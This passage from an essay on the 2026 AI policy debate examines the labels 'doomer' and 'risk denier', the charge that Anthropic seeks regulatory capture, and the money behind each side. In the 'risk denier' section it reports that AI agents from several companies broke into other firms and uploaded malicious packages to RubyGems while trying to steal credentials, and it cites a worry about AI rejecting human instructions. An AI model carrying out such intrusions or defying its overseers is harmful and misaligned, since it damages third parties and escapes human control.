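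"Doomer" often means little more than "more worried than I am". Earlier in 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* applied the word to the White House, which was planning safety evaluations for the most advanced models. Trump's officials were doomers compared with their own previous policy. By September, Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

QOSHE's *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026) recalls that Sacks had earlier cast Amodei as one of a group of "committed leftists" and "doomers". Amodei has given money to liberal causes and criticised Trump, so the "leftist" label has some basis, but it doesn't fit everyone who fears AI. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Steve Bannon wants strict limits, and in Politico's poll the same share of each party's supporters expected AI to destroy humanity.

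Sacks is more worried about superintelligence than his insults suggest. In May 2025 he called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate concern, though he thought people were exaggerating it without evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, also quotes him as saying his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein". A pessimist could agree with nearly all of this, but Sacks blames Anthropic's way of training Claude, whereas MIRI thinks nobody's method would work.

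### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks has made his main charge against Anthropic since at least October 2025, when he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He means that Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that Anthropic can afford to follow but its rivals can't. He thinks a federal agency that tested models before release would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In his view, China would win while American companies waited in line.

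The leaders of the three most advanced American companies do want something of the kind. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares their proposals from the summer of 2026. Amodei favours a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model. Hassabis prefers a body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, which the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. Altman suggests an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three companies already employ the lawyers and security staff that certification would require, and a start-up would struggle to match them.

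Amodei answers that he tries to write proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules Amodei has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or cover only the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

Such exemptions help small companies but not mid-sized ones. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would spend less than 0.1% of that on compliance. A rival with $600 million in revenue would spend about 8%. The burden would fall hardest on companies that had just grown large enough to threaten bigger ones.

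If a company is seeking regulatory capture, that should show in what it asks for. The table lists some things a company trying to shut out rivals would probably do and compares them with the record of Anthropic, the main target of the charge.

| What a company seeking capture would probably do | What Anthropic or Amodei has done |
|---|---|
| Ask for rules that large companies can meet more easily | Asked for mandatory outside testing, with exemptions for smaller companies |
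| Ask for relief from competition law | Asked for it, so that rivals can agree on a pace |
| Refuse to slow down unless rivals do | Made no promise to slow down alone |
| Seek protection from lawsuits | Opposed any weakening of existing liability |
| Ask Congress to override stricter state laws | Argued that states should be free to go further in most areas |

The first three rows fit the charge, but a sincere company in a race would also do what the second and third describe. If Anthropic feared catastrophe and believed a less careful rival would overtake it, it would want an agreement and would hesitate to stop on its own. The last two rows are better evidence because sincerity and self-protection predict different things. A company whose main aim was to protect itself would be unlikely to turn down a shield against lawsuits or a single set of federal rules. But Amodei risks little by making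 these statements until Congress writes a bill, and what his lobbyists do then will be more informative than his essays.

His critics can point to a sentence in his September essay, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure people who think companies would lose too much by slowing down, but the arrangement he describes would also let the leading companies stay ahead.

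The critics contradict one another about how the rules would hurt competition, though any one of them could be right. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance and Sacks fear that much the same regulation would entrench those leaders. The investor Michael Burry called the appeal self-serving because competitors were catching up quickly, while Sacks described a duopoly and noted that the two companies claimed their lead was growing.

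Sacks's dare has a similar problem. He told the companies to stop pretending that they needed relief from competition law, then wrote that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to agree "not to build it". An agreement between rivals to hold back their products is the kind that draws scrutiny under competition law. Sacks could reply that each company can decide for itself, and OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks after the July break-in. But a company that stops alone gives up its lead without knowing whether the others will follow, so refusing to stop wouldn't show that its fear was fake.

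He argues more persuasively that Anthropic and OpenAI have ordinary business reasons to give up some speed for reliability. After the Hugging Face attack, a company whose agents enable a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims, and customers want products that behave predictably. These reasons undermine the idea that the companies are acting purely from altruism, but they also undermine his case against them, because they can explain a slowdown without a plot against start-ups.

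Even if Anthropic wants regulatory capture, the rules might still be worth having. Kahn gives the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants even though its food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to meet. The motives of whoever proposes a test for biological weapons matter less than whether the test works and how many companies can afford to take it. METR's independence matters for the same reason. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and a law could address that by letting several evaluators compete and requiring them to disclose their funding.

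### The accelerationists' own investments

Those who accuse doomers of self-interest can face the same charge. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so more builders mean more customers, and Zvi thinks this partly explains Huang's enthusiasm for open models. The New Republic notes that the billionaire Peter Thiel and his Silicon Valley network paid for Vance's rise. Sacks is a technology investor, and Marc Andreessen's firm makes its money from start-ups that regulation might slow.

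Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) more generously describes the two sides as holding "competing theories of danger". Huang and Zuckerberg fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread before anyone can contain them. Each man's fear suits his company's interests. That is a good reason to check the arguments, but it applies equally to both sides, so it cannot show which danger is greater.

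Commercial interest also doesn't predict very well what people say. By Dossier's account, Microsoft joined Meta, IBM and others in warning Congress against blanket restrictions on open-weight models, but Microsoft's chief executive then backed pacing. Musk supported Amodei even though xAI would have to meet the new rules and doesn't have the lead they might protect. His support could still be self-interested, since a company that is behind gains if the leaders slow down. But if supporting the call and opposing it both count as proof of greed, greed can't explain why someone chose one side over the other.

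Both sides put money into the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, Brockman and other backers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. These were opening sums rather than campaign totals, but they show that the side accusing others of buying influence was also spending heavily to gain it. OpenAI's leaders were split too, as Brockman, its president, had helped to fund the accelerationists' committee about a year before the company's chief executive endorsed a slower pace.

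### "AI risk denier"

The opposite insult, "risk denier", appeared in the headline of a *Nation* article on 14 September, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). The article compared that summer's incidents to cockroaches, since a person who sees one can expect more. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a widely used code library. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there and tried to steal passwords and keys, while OpenAI called what they did "benign".

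"Doomer" implies that someone sees a danger that isn't there, while "denier" implies that they refuse to see a real one. "Denier" also echoes climate denial, which suggests dishonesty or a financial motive. It is a fair word for someone who claims the break-ins never happened, because the companies have admitted them. It is unfair to someone who accepts that they happened but still thinks extinction is very unlikely, because that is a forecast and there is no settled science for it to contradict. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of extinction of 5%.

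"Denier" is as vague as "doomer". It can mean someone who rejects the chance of extinction or someone who rejects every risk from AI. Steven Pinker rejects the chance of extinction but worries about bioterrorism and wants independent oversight. Hardly anyone prominent rejects every risk. Sacks considers several of the risks legitimate, and even Trump was willing to have some guardrails the day before he called the danger a hoax.

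"Doomer" and "denier" both let people dismiss an argument without answering it, whichever side started the name-calling. People who say "doomer" sometimes defend it by saying that the other side started it with "denier", but nobody has established who did.

### Should anyone say "doomer"?

People worried about AI were objecting to the word long before September 2026. Their main complaint is that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% can simply lower the figure to 10% after reading a good counter-argument, but if she is *a doomer*, changing her mind means leaving a group and perhaps disappointing her friends. The essayist Paul Graham has argued that people can't have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of their identity, which is why debates about religion and politics are so often unproductive. Beliefs about AI already tend to cluster among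 people who know one another, and naming these clusters makes them easier to see and to fight over.

Social media are probably the main cause of the tribalism, because they reward people for performing in front of their followers. People often argue that dropping one word therefore wouldn't help. A word can still make the tribalism somewhat worse, though, and writers can choose their words more easily than they can redesign X.

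The second complaint is that outsiders impose the label. Effective altruists and rationalists chose their names, while few people called themselves doomers before someone else did. The word also echoes the dismissive "OK boomer". Geoffrey Hinton, who would qualify under the loosest definition, rejects the label. In most other subjects, people would consider it rude to keep using a name that a group had rejected. But groups sometimes adopt an insult until it no longer offends, and some people in AI safety circles in Berkeley have used "doomer" among themselves without malice.

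Opponents of the word also object that it is ambiguous. They prefer a specific description, such as "people who put the chance of doom above 80%". They see the extra length as an advantage, because it makes talking about people more laborious than talking about arguments.

The best defence of "doomer" is that a real group exists and needs a name. Its members think that superintelligence is coming, that present methods can't control it and that governments should stop it, and they spend a lot of money campaigning for this. "AI safety" was once the usual name, but it now covers so much other work that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it up and proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is unlikely to catch on outside his circle. "AI pessimist" is politer but less accurate, and one defender of "doomer" said he would rather be rude than inaccurate if he had to choose. "AI pessimist" also fits Timnit Gebru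 and Emily Bender, who are deeply pessimistic about AI but dismiss talk of extinction, and it describes only an expectation, when a speaker may want to refer to the whole set of beliefs.

That is a fair defence when the word refers to MIRI and people who share its programme, but it doesn't cover how Dossier used the word in September 2026. Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary, Amodei rejects a pause, and Altman was until recently a leading accelerationist. A name that includes all three no longer identifies the group that was supposed to need a name, so using it is both rude and inaccurate. "Supporters of a ban" and "supporters of pacing" are a little longer, but they make clear what each group wants.

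Some people have adopted the word themselves. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who thinks the danger is grave, calls his podcast *Doom Debates* and invites people who disagree with him to argue about their p(doom). The title makes doom the subject of the debate rather than a label for the guests, which avoids most of the problem of treating it as an identity. A 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc*, has the subtitle *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a word that combines "apocalypse" and "optimist". It would suit Hinton and Amodei better than "boomer" or "doomer", since both fear a catastrophe from AI and also hope it will cure most diseases.
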